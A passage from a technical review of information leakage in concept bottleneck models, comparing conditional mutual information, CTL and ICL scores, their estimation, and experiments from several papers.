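I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c stands for all the true concepts and ĉ for all the predicted ones. It is the drop in uncertainty about the label when someone who already knows every true concept also receives the predicted ones.

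Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, defined leakage by the same formula some months earlier. They estimate it with decision trees, while Makonnen and colleagues train two general-purpose classifiers.

### Values on the four encodings

| Encoding | H(y \| c) | H(y \| ĉ, c) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
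| C | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In B and C, both label values are equally likely given the true concepts, and the outputs supply the missing u. The split in C makes no difference because the measure uses all outputs together.

In A and D, the true concepts already determine the label. No uncertainty is left for the outputs to remove, so the measure is zero even though ĉ₁ holds a full copy of c₂ in A. NIS has the opposite pattern, with a raised value only on A and D. (For a single concept whose true value can be recovered from its output, the measure equals the excess that concepts-task leakage, CTL, is defined by.)

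The zeros for A and D are instances of a general rule. The measure can never exceed H(y | c), so it is zero whenever the true concepts determine the label, however impure each output is. The majority-vote bird data are one example. Ragkousis and Parbhoo call that data set concept-complete, and they kept only 45 of its 112 attributes so that there would be leakage to study. A nearly complete concept list keeps the measure close to zero. If the true concepts leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the label, no model can score above 0.1 bits.

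### Errors that reveal the label

The measure also responds to mistakes if they are systematic. Suppose a hard CBM has one concept c₁, a fair bit, and its 0/1 prediction ĉ₁ is wrong exactly when u = 1, which happens in 10% of cases, so concept accuracy is 90%. Anyone who has both c₁ and ĉ₁ can infer that u = 1 when they differ.

If the label is c₁ XOR u, then ĉ₁ equals the label. A label predictor given ĉ₁ is always right, while one given the true concept c₁ is right 90% of the time. The measure is 0.47 bits, the entropy of u, and it seems fair to call this leakage.

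Now suppose the label is u itself. The measure is again 0.47 bits, but this time the model cannot use any of that information. The label predictor receives ĉ₁ without c₁, so it cannot detect errors in ĉ₁, and ĉ₁ alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of u. Because the measure conditions on the true concepts, which the model never receives, it can include information the model cannot use. In practice, the other outputs may help. With 112 correlated attributes, a prediction inconsistent with the rest is probably an error, and a label predictor can learn what such errors indicate.

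Random errors don't increase this measure. If ĉ₁ is wrong in 10% of cases for reasons unrelated to the label, comparing it with c₁ gives no information about y, so the measure is zero. It is also zero for an output that is pure noise, although such an output raises OIS.

Saralajew and colleagues' audit of the bird data suggests that informative errors are common in trained models. They trained a joint CBM on the per-photograph annotations, rounded its concept scores to 0 or 1, and fitted a logistic regression to identify the species from the rounded scores. It was right for 52.1% of photographs, compared with 37.5% for the best classifier given the annotations. The rounded predictions matched the annotations in about 80% of cases, so the mismatches must contain considerable information about the species.

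Some of those mismatches are probably the annotator's mistakes. If the annotator missed a black wing that the model detected, the prediction counts as an error and the species information in it counts as leakage. Because the measure assumes c is correct, it cannot distinguish annotation mistakes from real leakage.

### Two classifiers and their calibration

To estimate the measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average −log p on test examples estimates one of the two entropies, and the difference between them is the leakage estimate. On encoding B, the first classifier can do no better than assign each label a probability of 0.5, which gives an average −log p of 1 bit. The second can assign the correct label a probability of 1, which gives an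 average of 0 bits.

The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that labels given a probability of 90% are correct 90% of the time. Suppose a classifier for a two-valued label is right in 90% of cases but always claims 99%. Its average is

0.9 × 0.014 + 0.1 × 6.64 = 0.68 bits,

while the same predictions with an honest 90% would cost 0.47. Overconfidence alone has added 0.21 bits of apparent uncertainty. If this happens to the classifier with both inputs, the leakage estimate comes out 0.21 bits too low. If it happens to the other one, the estimate is too high by the same amount.

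Makonnen and colleagues correct for this by *temperature scaling*, which divides the classifier's unbounded scores by a constant chosen on validation data. In the example, the score for 99% is 4.6, and dividing it by 2.1 gives 2.2, the score for 90%. The most probable label stays the same. A single constant can correct uniform overconfidence, but not a classifier that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. The researchers acknowledge that they used only a basic method.

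Calibration doesn't remove the whole error, because a well-calibrated classifier can still miss a pattern. On average, each classifier's cost is the true entropy plus a non-negative penalty for imperfect probabilities. Therefore

estimate = true leakage + penalty of the first classifier − penalty of the second.

The estimate can err in either direction, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The second classifier has twice as many inputs and usually the harder learning problem. When its penalty exceeds that of the first by more than the true leakage, the estimate is negative, which no real amount of information can be. (Theories of usable information treat what a limited classifier can extract as a quantity in its own right.)

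### Leakage planted in synthetic data

Makonnen and colleagues presented the measure, with tests on synthetic data, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. To control how much the outputs leak, they constructed the predicted concepts directly in the main experiment instead of training a CBM.

Each observation starts with d normally distributed input features. A random matrix mixes the first b features into one score per true concept, a sigmoid turns each score into a probability, and a random draw with that probability sets the concept to 0 or 1. A second random matrix mixes the remaining d − b features into a leakage term for each concept. The predicted concept is the sigmoid of the concept score plus this term plus noise.

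A small network with random weights takes the true concepts and the leakage terms as input and outputs probabilities for five classes, from which the researchers draw the label. The leakage terms affect both the label and the predicted concepts, but not the true concepts. Raising b moves features from the leaking group to the concept group, so the estimate should fall. A second control leaves some features out of both groups, but the researchers set it to zero throughout.

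They varied the other settings as follows:

- 500, 2,000 or 10,000 observations, of which 70% served for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing
- 500 or 2,500 features
- 50 or 200 concepts
- a noise variance of 0.5 or 2
- a neural network with one hidden layer (MLP), a random forest, or XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones

For each combination they tested 30 values of b and averaged the estimates over five runs.

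In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as b rose. XGBoost gave the clearest and most stable decline, with some fluctuation when there were many concepts and high noise. The MLP did reasonably well at low noise but varied more in the harder settings, and it occasionally produced negative values. The random forest did worst, with small, often negative estimates that hardly changed with b in many settings. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to the forest's poor probability estimates.

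They report that all negative estimates occurred in "the smallest dataset setting (d=500)". It is unclear whether this means 500 features or 500 observations, because d is the number of features in their notation, but 500 is the smallest value of both. They attribute the negative estimates to the limited number of runs, but every setting had five. If they mean 500 observations, a shortage of training data is a more likely cause. The classifiers would then learn from 350 examples, and with 200 concepts the second classifier would have 400 inputs. The test set would have 75 examples, so the averages would also be noisy.

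Two other findings probably depend on the design of the simulation. The decline was clearer with 2,500 features than with 500. But b had to lie between k and d − k, where k is the number of concepts, so the range of leakage differed a great deal between settings:

| Features | Concepts | Share of features that leak, from lowest to highest b |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 90% to 10% |
| 500 | 200 | 60% to 40% |
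| 2,500 | 50 | 98% to 2% |
| 2,500 | 200 | 92% to 8% |

With 500 features and 200 concepts, the 30 levels span only a fifth of the possible range. A trend would be hard to detect over that range with any estimator, which could explain much of the apparent advantage of high dimensions.

Estimates were also generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a narrow bottleneck increases the potential for leakage and that more concepts let the model encode the true information more faithfully. That might well happen in a trained CBM, but here the predicted concepts come from a formula rather than a trained model, and the formula is the same for 50 and 200 concepts.

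### What the declining trend establishes

The decline shows that the estimator can rank representations by how much they leak, at least when the data and the classifier stay the same and the differences are large. It doesn't show that the estimates are accurate in bits, because the researchers know b but don't compute the true value of I(y; ĉ | c) for any setting. An estimator that always returned half the true value, or one that was always 0.3 bits too high, would also produce a downward curve. Cases with a known answer, such as encodings B and C, would test the accuracy of the estimates directly.

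The simulated leakage also differs from that of a typical bird model, whose concept predictions are about 97% accurate. The leakage terms here are large enough to push many predicted concepts to the wrong side of 0.5. With 50 concepts and 500 independent features of mean zero and unit variance, the predicted and true concepts agree in only about 60% of cases at the lowest b and about 90% at the highest. Much of the planted information therefore reaches the classifiers through wrong concept predictions, so the simulation is a weak test of how well the estimator detects small variations in outputs that are all on the correct side of 0.5.

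In a preliminary experiment closer to practice, Makonnen and colleagues trained joint soft CBMs on the same synthetic features, concepts and labels, with 10,000 observations, 1,000 features and b = 160. They varied the number of concepts and the weight λ on the concept loss. Models trained with a lower λ should leak more, and the estimates did fall as λ rose, for every number of concepts. The estimates were lower overall than in the fully synthetic experiment.

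This is encouraging, since the leakage arose in training and the estimator still ordered the models as expected. But a higher λ also tends to make the concept predictions more accurate, which leaves fewer errors that could reveal the label. The estimates alone can't show whether they fell because of fewer errors or cleaner values within the correct predictions.

### A normalised version and its best value

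The number of bits depends on how much label information the concept list leaves out, so Makonnen and colleagues propose dividing the measure by I(x; y | c), the label information that the whole input x holds beyond the true concepts. The ratio is the share of this extra information that passes through the bottleneck. Computing the ratio requires a third classifier with access to the input, and they did not test it. Encodings B and C would both get a ratio of 1, while A and D would get 0/0, which is undefined.

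Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the best value of this ratio is near 1, not 0, when the concept list is incomplete. His definition of benign leakage requires the representation to preserve roughly all of I(x; y | c) and to keep this surplus separate from the component that an intervention changes. On a version of the bird data with only 22 concepts, he compared an independently trained soft CBM with one that had 500 additional unnamed outputs, which he trained to predict the label well after all concepts had been corrected. The soft CBM without the extra outputs identified 47.6% of the birds, and the one with them identified 73.3%. Their concept AUCs were almost the same.

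The conditional measure covers only the first of his two requirements. Suppose a model for the task in B had a separate output for u and kept ĉ₁ pure. The measure would still be 1 bit, but a user could now overwrite ĉ₁ without deleting u. Distinguishing this model from B would require measuring the named outputs separately from the extra one.

### Estimates on real data

Makonnen and colleagues left real data to future work, and later papers mostly use other scores. *Measuring What Matters* reports CTL and interconcept leakage, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses CTL as a training penalty. The closest methods applied to real data are the earlier tree method and a variant that replaces the label with attributes withheld from the model.

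Ragkousis and Parbhoo first train a decision tree on the true 0/1 concepts. Each of its end points, or leaves, holds examples that the tree cannot separate further. They then use a second tree to split each leaf by the predicted probabilities of the concepts on the path to it. They estimate leakage as the reduction in label entropy from this split.

One leaf of the bird tree, for example, contains both red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which the 45 retained attributes don't distinguish. The second tree separates them by the predicted probability of "solid breast pattern", which is below 70% for the red-bellied birds and higher for most of the red-headed ones. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because the red-headed woodpecker's breast is plain white, while the red-bellied woodpecker's often has orange dots.

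Another test used handwritten sixes, eights and nines, with the length, thickness and width of the digits as concepts. The first tree had 15 leaves, and probabilities from a separately trained concept predictor allowed further splits in three of them. The largest reduction in label entropy was 0.23 bits, in a leaf where label accuracy rose from 45% to 58%. With a jointly trained predictor, the reduction in the same leaf was 0.97 bits and accuracy reached 81%, which fits the expectation that joint training leaks more.

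The tree estimate can overstate leakage, because the first tree may stop before it has used all the label information in the true concepts. In data on intensive-care patients, Ragkousis and Parbhoo required each group to contain at least 150 patients, and the second tree made a leaking split on the predicted kidney condition. When they lowered the minimum to 70, the first tree split the same group by the true condition of the cardiovascular system, and no leaking split was needed. The size of the estimate therefore depends on the minimum group size as well as on the model.

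On the bird dataset, total leakage fell as more groups of attributes were added. It had to fall eventually, because H(y | c) is an upper bound on the measure and reaches zero with the full list. With the 45 attributes, the extra splits raised species accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.4%, so most of these splits may reflect chance patterns in the training photographs, where a group could be as small as one photograph.

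Almudévar and colleagues use the two-classifier estimate with withheld attributes as the target. They give the CBM some of a data set's attributes as concepts and withhold the rest. For each withheld attribute n, one classifier predicts n from the true concepts, and another also receives the model's representation. They divide the difference by H(n) and average over the withheld attributes. The result is the average percentage of the uncertainty about a withheld attribute that the representation removes beyond what the true concepts remove.

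The MPI3D and Shapes3D datasets in the table contain images with known factors such as colour and position. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. The last row shows results for the researchers' own model, with its penalty on surplus information at the highest setting.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
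| CBM | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| CBM with strongest penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

On CIFAR-10 and the bird data set, the CBM retains about as much information about the withheld attributes as an ordinary network that learned no concepts. The embedding model retains more than the ordinary network on MPI3D and CIFAR-10. The penalty removes this extra information on the two artificial data sets but barely reduces it on CIFAR-10. On the bird data set, the margins of error are about one percentage point, and only the drop to 2.4% is larger than that, by a slight amount.

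The low values for the birds and AwA2 don't necessarily mean that these models leak little. In the majority-vote bird data, the attributes a model receives nearly identify the species, and the species determines every withheld attribute. This leaves little uncertainty for any representation to remove. Because Almudévar and colleagues divide by H(n) rather than H(n | c), the percentage stays low whatever the representation contains. We therefore can't tell from the 18.5% on CIFAR-10 and the 3.8% on the birds which of the two CBMs leaks more.

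## Excess information concept by concept and between pairs of concepts

The conditional measure can't detect leakage on the majority-vote bird data because its baseline is the full list of true concepts. Parisini and colleagues use a smaller baseline. They compare each predicted concept with its true counterpart to get the concepts-task leakage (CTL) score, and each pair of predicted concepts with the corresponding true pair to get the interconcept leakage (ICL) score. A model can therefore get a high score even if the true concepts together determine the label.

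### The formulas and their values

For a single concept, CTL is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

The numerator is the label information in the output minus the label information in the true concept. Dividing by H(y) turns the difference into a share of the total uncertainty about the label, and the maximum replaces negative results with zero. The model's CTL is the average over all concepts.

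For a pair of concepts, ICL is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ))).

Each fraction is 0 when the two variables are independent and 1 when they determine each other. The model's ICL is the average over all pairs. (Real outputs are continuous, so the scores have to be estimated, and their entropies need a different definition. The values below use the exact discrete entropies of the four encodings.)

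| Encoding | CTL of ĉ₁ | Average CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.616 | 0.308 | 0.707 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In A, the label is c₁ OR c₂, which is 1 in three of four cases, so H(y) is 0.811 bits. The output ĉ₁ encodes both concepts and determines the label, so I(ĉ₁; y) is also 0.811. Knowing the true c₁ leaves one bit of uncertainty about y when c₁ is 0 and none when it is 1, or half a bit on average, so I(c₁; y) is 0.311. Dividing the difference of 0.5 bits by H(y) gives ĉ₁ a score of 0.616. The output ĉ₂ is pure and scores 0, so the average is 0.308. For ICL, the two outputs share one bit, the value of c₂. Their entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, so the first fraction is 1/√2 = 0.707, and the second is 0 because the true concepts are independent.

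In B, ĉ₁ determines the label and c₁ alone gives no information about it, so ĉ₁ gets the maximum score of 1. The hidden bit u appears in only one output, so the outputs share no information and ICL is 0.

Both scores are 0 for C and D because no single output or pair of outputs shows excess information. In D, ĉ₃ has exactly as much label information as c₃. The model's second copy of c₃ can be detected only from ĉ₁, ĉ₂ and ĉ₃ together, and ICL considers at most two outputs at a time.

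The maximum CTL depends on the concept. Since I(ĉᵢ; y) cannot exceed H(y), CTLᵢ cannot exceed 1 − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y). The 0.616 in A equals this maximum. A concept that determines the label by itself always scores 0, whatever else its output encodes.

The number of classes also affects CTL. With 200 equally common bird species, H(y) is 7.64 bits, so one extra bit about the species in an output gives a CTL of 0.13, compared with 1 in encoding B. CTL values from tasks with different labels are therefore not directly comparable.

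Averaging dilutes isolated leaks, as it does in OIS. Suppose one of the 112 bird attributes is present in half of the species, its output identifies the species completely, and all other outputs are clean. That output scores 0.87, but the model's CTL is 0.008. A single contaminated pair among the 6,216 can add at most 0.00016 to ICL. The individual values are therefore more useful for finding a few badly contaminated concepts.

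The cut-off at zero keeps a badly learnt concept from offsetting a leak in another. It also turns random estimation errors into apparent leakage, because it removes only the negative errors. If a clean model's CTL estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, their average after the cut-off is about 0.008, the same as in the bird example.

### Leaked information minus lost information

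CTL doesn't measure leaked information alone. The chain rule of mutual information splits the label information in ĉᵢ and cᵢ together in two ways:

I(ĉᵢ, cᵢ; y) = I(cᵢ; y) + I(ĉᵢ; y | cᵢ) = I(ĉᵢ; y) + I(cᵢ; y | ĉᵢ).

Rearranging gives

I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) = I(ĉᵢ; y | cᵢ) − I(cᵢ; y | ĉᵢ).

The first term on the right is the label information that the output adds to the true concept. The second is the label information in the true concept that the output has lost. CTL subtracts the second from the first and divides the result by H(y).

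When the output determines its true concept, as it does in all four encodings, no information is lost and the second term is zero. A model that makes concept errors can lose information, and this loss can cancel out a leak.

Suppose the label y is c₁ OR u, where u is an unannotated fair bit, and ĉ₁ equals u instead of c₁. The label depends on c₁ and u in the same way, so I(ĉ₁; y) and I(c₁; y) are both 0.311 bits. CTL is therefore 0, even though all the label information in ĉ₁ comes from u, and ĉ₁ has leaked half a bit of label information and lost another half bit.

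Concept accuracy of only 50% would reveal this replacement, but a partial replacement is harder to notice. Suppose ĉ₁ is copied from u in a random 20% of cases and from c₁ in the rest. Concept accuracy is then 90%, and CTL is still exactly 0, because ĉ₁ and y have the same joint distribution whichever bit is copied. The leak and the loss are each 0.054 bits.

If the replacement is less informative than the concept, the difference is negative and the cut-off hides it. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies both scores to models that diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome, and interprets a negative difference as poor concept learning rather than leakage. The identity supports the interpretation as poor concept learning but does not rule out leakage. A negative difference means that the output has lost more label information than it has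 gained, and the gain can still be considerable.

Netting also has an advantage over the conditional measure. For the hard CBM whose only concept prediction, ĉ₁, is wrong exactly when u = 1, the conditional measure is 0.47 bits whether or not the label predictor can use the information. CTL is 0 when the label is u, because ĉ₁ alone carries no information about u, and 0.47 bits when the label is c₁ XOR u, where the label predictor can use the information.

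*Quantifying unique information* (2013) separates the information that two variables hold about a third into a part they share, a part unique to each, and a *synergistic* part available only from both together. Comparing u with the prediction's errors requires both ĉ₁ and c₁, so the information from this comparison is synergistic. It appears in both terms of the identity and cancels, so the difference equals the information unique to the output minus the information unique to the true concept.

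### Information shared by two outputs

ICL compares ĉᵢ with the other *output*, ĉⱼ, while the purity matrix behind OIS compares it with the other *annotation*, cⱼ, so ICL can detect unannotated information when both outputs encode it. Suppose ĉ₁ encodes c₁ and u, and ĉ₂ encodes c₂ and u. The outputs share one bit and have 2 bits of entropy each, so ICL is 0.5. OIS is 0 because u is not an annotated concept.

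ICL can also fail to detect leakage. Suppose ĉ₁ encodes c₂, but the model has failed to learn c₂, so ĉ₂ is noise. The two outputs then share no information and ICL is 0, even though a probe could still predict c₂ from ĉ₁.

The normalisation can also hide leakage. Each fraction in ICL has its own denominator, so adding unrelated information to an output lowers the first fraction and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose black wings and black tails agree in 95% of birds and each occurs in half of them. The true concepts share 0.714 bits, and the second fraction is 0.714. Now let ĉ₁ encode black wings, a full copy of black tails and one unrelated random bit, while ĉ₂ is pure. The outputs share 1 bit, but H(ĉ₁) is 2.29 bits, so the first fraction is 0.661. The difference is negative, so ICL is 0 despite the complete copy.

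*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids this by dividing both terms by the entropies of the predicted concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ))).

In the wings-and-tails example, this gives 0.19. For encoding A, both versions give 0.707, because the true concepts share no information, which makes the second term zero. The two versions therefore differ only when the true concepts are correlated, as they usually are in real data. The paper presents its formula as the measure of Parisini and colleagues, so readers could easily assume that values from the two papers are comparable.

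The version with a common denominator also shrinks when an unrelated bit enters an output, but only proportionally, so a positive excess cannot become negative.

### Ranking two models

Parisini and colleagues compare the two scores separately instead of combining them into one number. They count a model as leaking more than another if one of its scores is higher and the other is comparable. If one model has the higher CTL and the other has the higher ICL, the criterion doesn't rank them.

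Suppose one model had the scores of encoding A (CTL 0.308, ICL 0.707) and another model for the same task had those of encoding B (CTL 0.5, ICL 0). The criterion wouldn't rank them. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* plots the average of CTL and ICL in one of its comparisons. By that average, the first model would be leakier, at 0.51 against 0.25. But averaging assumes that a unit of CTL matters as much as a unit of ICL, and nothing in the definitions supports that assumption. It seems better to leave such cases undecided.

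The criterion also depends on what counts as comparable. A small difference in CTL prevents a ranking if it is real but can be ignored if it is noise, so applying the criterion requires error margins. The criterion also can't rank two pairs of scores that both look clean, and C and D would tie with a model that leaks nothing.

In the respiratory study, CTL did not differ materially between the models, so the ranking depended on ICL. The comparison is clearer in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which trains a group of CBMs with a penalty that pushes their concept predictions apart. This penalty might encourage the models to encode extra information in their outputs. On the AwA2 animal images, the group's mean CTL was 0.157, compared with 0.184 for the baseline, and its mean ICL was also slightly lower. By both measures, the penalty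 did not increase leakage, at least on this data set.

Low scores are also uninformative for a model that doesn't predict the label from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports scores near zero, from a single training run, for an energy-based CBM, a variant that can predict the label directly from the image. Its concept outputs may be free of excess information, but they don't explain the prediction. Both scores are computed only from the outputs of g, so one needs to check separately what the label predictor receives.

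### Scores for concept embeddings

Concept embedding models need separate scores because they pass on vectors instead of single numbers. Parisini and colleagues consider concepts-task leakage part of these models' design. Their versions of the scores for embeddings omit the true-concept baseline.

Without a baseline, a positive value alone is not evidence of leakage. An embedding that encoded only c₁ in encoding A would still contain 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of label information, or 38%. Two clean embeddings for concepts that agree in 80% of cases would share 0.28 bits. The values can be used to rank embedding models trained on the same data, but they are not comparable with the CTL of an ordinary CBM.

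A further score measures what the researchers call alignment leakage in embedding models trained with interventions. During this training, the true concept value sometimes replaces the predicted probability, so the label predictor is trained on the vectors that a user's correction would select. The researchers found both interconcept and alignment leakage in embedding models, in addition to the leakage these models have by design.

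The usual defence of these models allows an embedding for "black wings" to carry extra information about the species. One can accept this and still expect the embedding not to duplicate the one for "black tail". If it does, correcting "black tail" leaves its old value available in the "black wings" vector.

### What makes models leak

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to identify four causes of leakage: weak concept supervision, logits, missing concepts and an ill-suited label predictor.

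**Weak concept supervision** means a low weight λ on the concept loss in joint training. In the cats and dogs example, leaking lowers the total loss as long as λ is below about 32. If λ is higher, the network can make the gap between the two probabilities smaller, since a gap of 0.002 adds only a tenth as much to the concept loss as a gap of 0.02.

Shrinking the gap doesn't change the mutual information in principle, but real outputs also vary for other reasons, and this variation hides the gap once it is small enough. A fall in measured leakage at higher λ can therefore mean either that the extra information is gone or that it can no longer be recovered. The two may have the same practical effect on a label predictor with limited precision.

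**Logits** make leaking cheaper, and the effect is easiest to see together with an **ill-suited label predictor**. Suppose the label is c₁ XOR c₂. The two concepts determine it completely, but a linear predictor that receives clean 0/1 values can get at most three of the four combinations right. Joint training can solve this by distorting the concept outputs:

| c₁, c₂ | Label | Probabilities ĉ₁, ĉ₂ | Sum | Logits ĉ₁, ĉ₂ | Sum |
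|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | −3, −3 | −6 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7 | −10, 3 | −7 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.7 | 3, −10 | −7 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 10, 10 | 20 |

The predictor now only needs to add the two outputs and check whether the sum is below 0.75, or below −6.5 for the logits. All concept predictions are still correct, but each output takes four values and so determines both concepts and the label. CTL and ICL are both 1, the maximum, while the conditional measure is 0.

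With probabilities, the distortion raises the average concept loss to 0.44 bits per prediction, compared with 0.15 for clean outputs of 0.1 and 0.9. With logits, the average loss is 0.035 bits, less than for a clean model whose logits are always 3 or −3.

In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, an ill-suited label predictor was associated with more leakage in seven of nine cases. The mechanism is convincing, but the count alone is modest evidence. If more and less leakage were equally likely, at least seven of nine cases would show more leakage about 9% of the time.

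The evidence on **missing concepts** is stronger. Leakage was higher with an incomplete concept list in 14 of 15 model classes. By the same calculation, a result at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, although the true probability is higher because the classes are unlikely to be fully independent.

As in encoding B, the explanation is that the label depends on a bit outside the list. Espinosa Zarlenga shows the downside of this tradeoff on the bird data, where missing concepts harm CBMs that limit task leakage, such as independently trained ones, more than other CBMs.

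The average CTL can rise when a concept is dropped from the list, even if the model has not changed. In encoding A, dropping c₂ and leaving ĉ₁ as it is raises CTL from 0.308 to 0.616, only because the average no longer includes the clean output. Comparing CTLᵢ for the concepts that are in both the full and the shortened list avoids this.

### A model trained to have low CTL

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests two remedies based on these causes, using models that receive both text and images. Its method, f-CBM, adds a leakage penalty to joint training and replaces the linear label predictor with a more flexible one.

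The main data set, N24News, contains news articles with photographs, sorted here into sports, music, food and technology. A language model generated 195 concepts, such as "athletic performance". Two other networks scored how well each text and image matched each concept, and the sum of the two scores serves as the "true" concept value. The baseline for leakage is therefore the output of trained networks, so any label information they added to these values is not counted as leakage.

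Before adding the penalty, the researchers examined an ordinary jointly trained model. Concepts predicted with large errors had higher CTL than the others, and concepts with higher CTL also had higher ICL. The researchers inferred that reducing CTL might be enough to reduce ICL too.

Part of the second relation follows from the definitions. For any two outputs,

I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) ≥ I(ĉᵢ; y) + I(ĉⱼ; y) − H(y).

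If each output holds 80% of the label information, the two must share at least 60% of it. Leaks about the same label therefore tend to appear as shared information too. A leak confined to one output, as in B, is an exception. Removing it would lower CTL but not ICL, which is already zero.

The penalty for each concept is the square of the CTL difference, without the cut-off:

([I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))².

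It therefore also penalises an output that has *less* label information than its true concept. The researchers chose this so that concepts would keep their legitimate information. But the penalty depends only on the amount of information, so by the identity above it is zero when an equally informative factor replaces a concept. Only the ordinary concept loss discourages such a replacement.

The scores for "athletic performance" illustrate the effect. Early in training, they were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but they also differed between technology, music and food articles. Athletic performance doesn't explain why food articles should score differently from technology articles. Later in training, the distributions for these three topics had nearly merged. The concept error had also fallen, so the penalty may not account for all of the change.

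In a separate test of the two components, the penalty lowered task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and substantially reduced ICL, while label accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The new label predictor reduced task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and roughly halved the concept error. This predictor learns a curve for each concept and adds the results, so it can represent thresholds and saturation but not interactions between concepts. For 0/1 concepts it is no more expressive than a linear predictor, so it would not help with the XOR label.

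The experiments compare f-CBM with several other models. CT-CBM selects a subset of concepts and uses a bypass during training to absorb label information that the concepts miss. The table gives CTL followed by ICL. The bird experiments use only 15 species, with text written from each bird's attributes.

| Data | Independent CBM | CT-CBM | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller network | 0.027, 0.004 | 0.377, 0.136 | 0.005, 0.005 |
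| Birds, smaller network | 0.032, 0.012 | 0.029, 0.007 | 0.026, 0.006 |
| Birds, larger network | 0.025, 0.006 | 0.065, 0.012 | 0.045, 0.010 |

On the news data, f-CBM leaks far less than CT-CBM by both scores. The bird results contradict the paper's claim that f-CBM beats all competitors on leakage by a large margin on every data set and network. Its margin over CT-CBM on the birds is tiny with the smaller network, and with the larger one the independent CBM has lower CTL and lower ICL, so it leaks less by the ranking criterion. The independent CBM is also much less accurate, identifying 72.3% of the birds against 85.3% for f-CBM.

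A model trained to minimise CTL should have low CTL, so the fall in ICL, which the penalty did not target directly, is more informative. In another informative test, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values on the news data. Only f-CBM improved consistently as they corrected more concepts, while CT-CBM got worse. The independent CBM levelled off and then declined slightly despite its low leakage scores, so low leakage does not seem to fully explain f-CBM's improvement.

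Some entries in the results need checking. With the smaller network, the independent CBM has identical label accuracy, concept error, CTL and ICL on N24News and DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia texts. With the larger network, its CTL on AG News, a set of news texts, is 0.922, while its ICL is 0.004. An average CTL of 0.922 would mean that a typical single output nearly determines the topic. Two such outputs would have to share at least 84% of the label's entropy, which is hard to reconcile with an ICL near zero. One of the two values is probably an error, although the published average ranks include it.

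## Tests that use label accuracy from irrelevant or partial concepts

CTL and ICL both subtract a baseline computed from the true concepts. The first leakage tests, from 2021, hardly needed one because they used concepts that carry no information about the label. If a model can still predict the label from its concept outputs better than chance, those outputs must contain information besides the concepts.

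Real concept lists are rarely irrelevant to the label, so later tests use incomplete lists and compare label predictions from the concept outputs with those from the true concepts. Most of these tests measure what information a classifier can extract from the outputs, not whether the model's own label predictor uses it.

### Fours and fives that never occur

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a CBM to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the researchers had removed every four and five from the training and test images. Both true concepts were therefore 0 for every image. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a label predictor given only the true concepts could do no better than guess.

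The researchers first trained the concept network without the parity labels, then froze it and trained a second network to predict parity from the two concept probabilities. The second network was correct on 69% of the test images. With two equally common labels, that accuracy requires the concept probabilities to contain at least 0.11 bits of information about the label, all of it surplus.

The information came from the overall appearance of the digits. The two outputs had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the first principal component, the direction in pixel space along which the images differ most. This component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

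The 69% is hard to generalise because the concepts have no positive examples. The concept network would therefore minimise its loss by outputting 0 for every image. Its outputs vary only because training stops before they all reach 0, so a longer training run or a different network could give a different result. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes such empty concepts from concepts that vary but are uninformative, and describes leakage with both.

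Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concepts that vary but have no meaning. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and defined each concept by a random plane through pixel space, with the concept present on one side and absent on the other. They then predicted parity from either the 0/1 concept values or a network's probabilities for them, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs:

| Random concepts | From 0/1 values | From probabilities | Difference |
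|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
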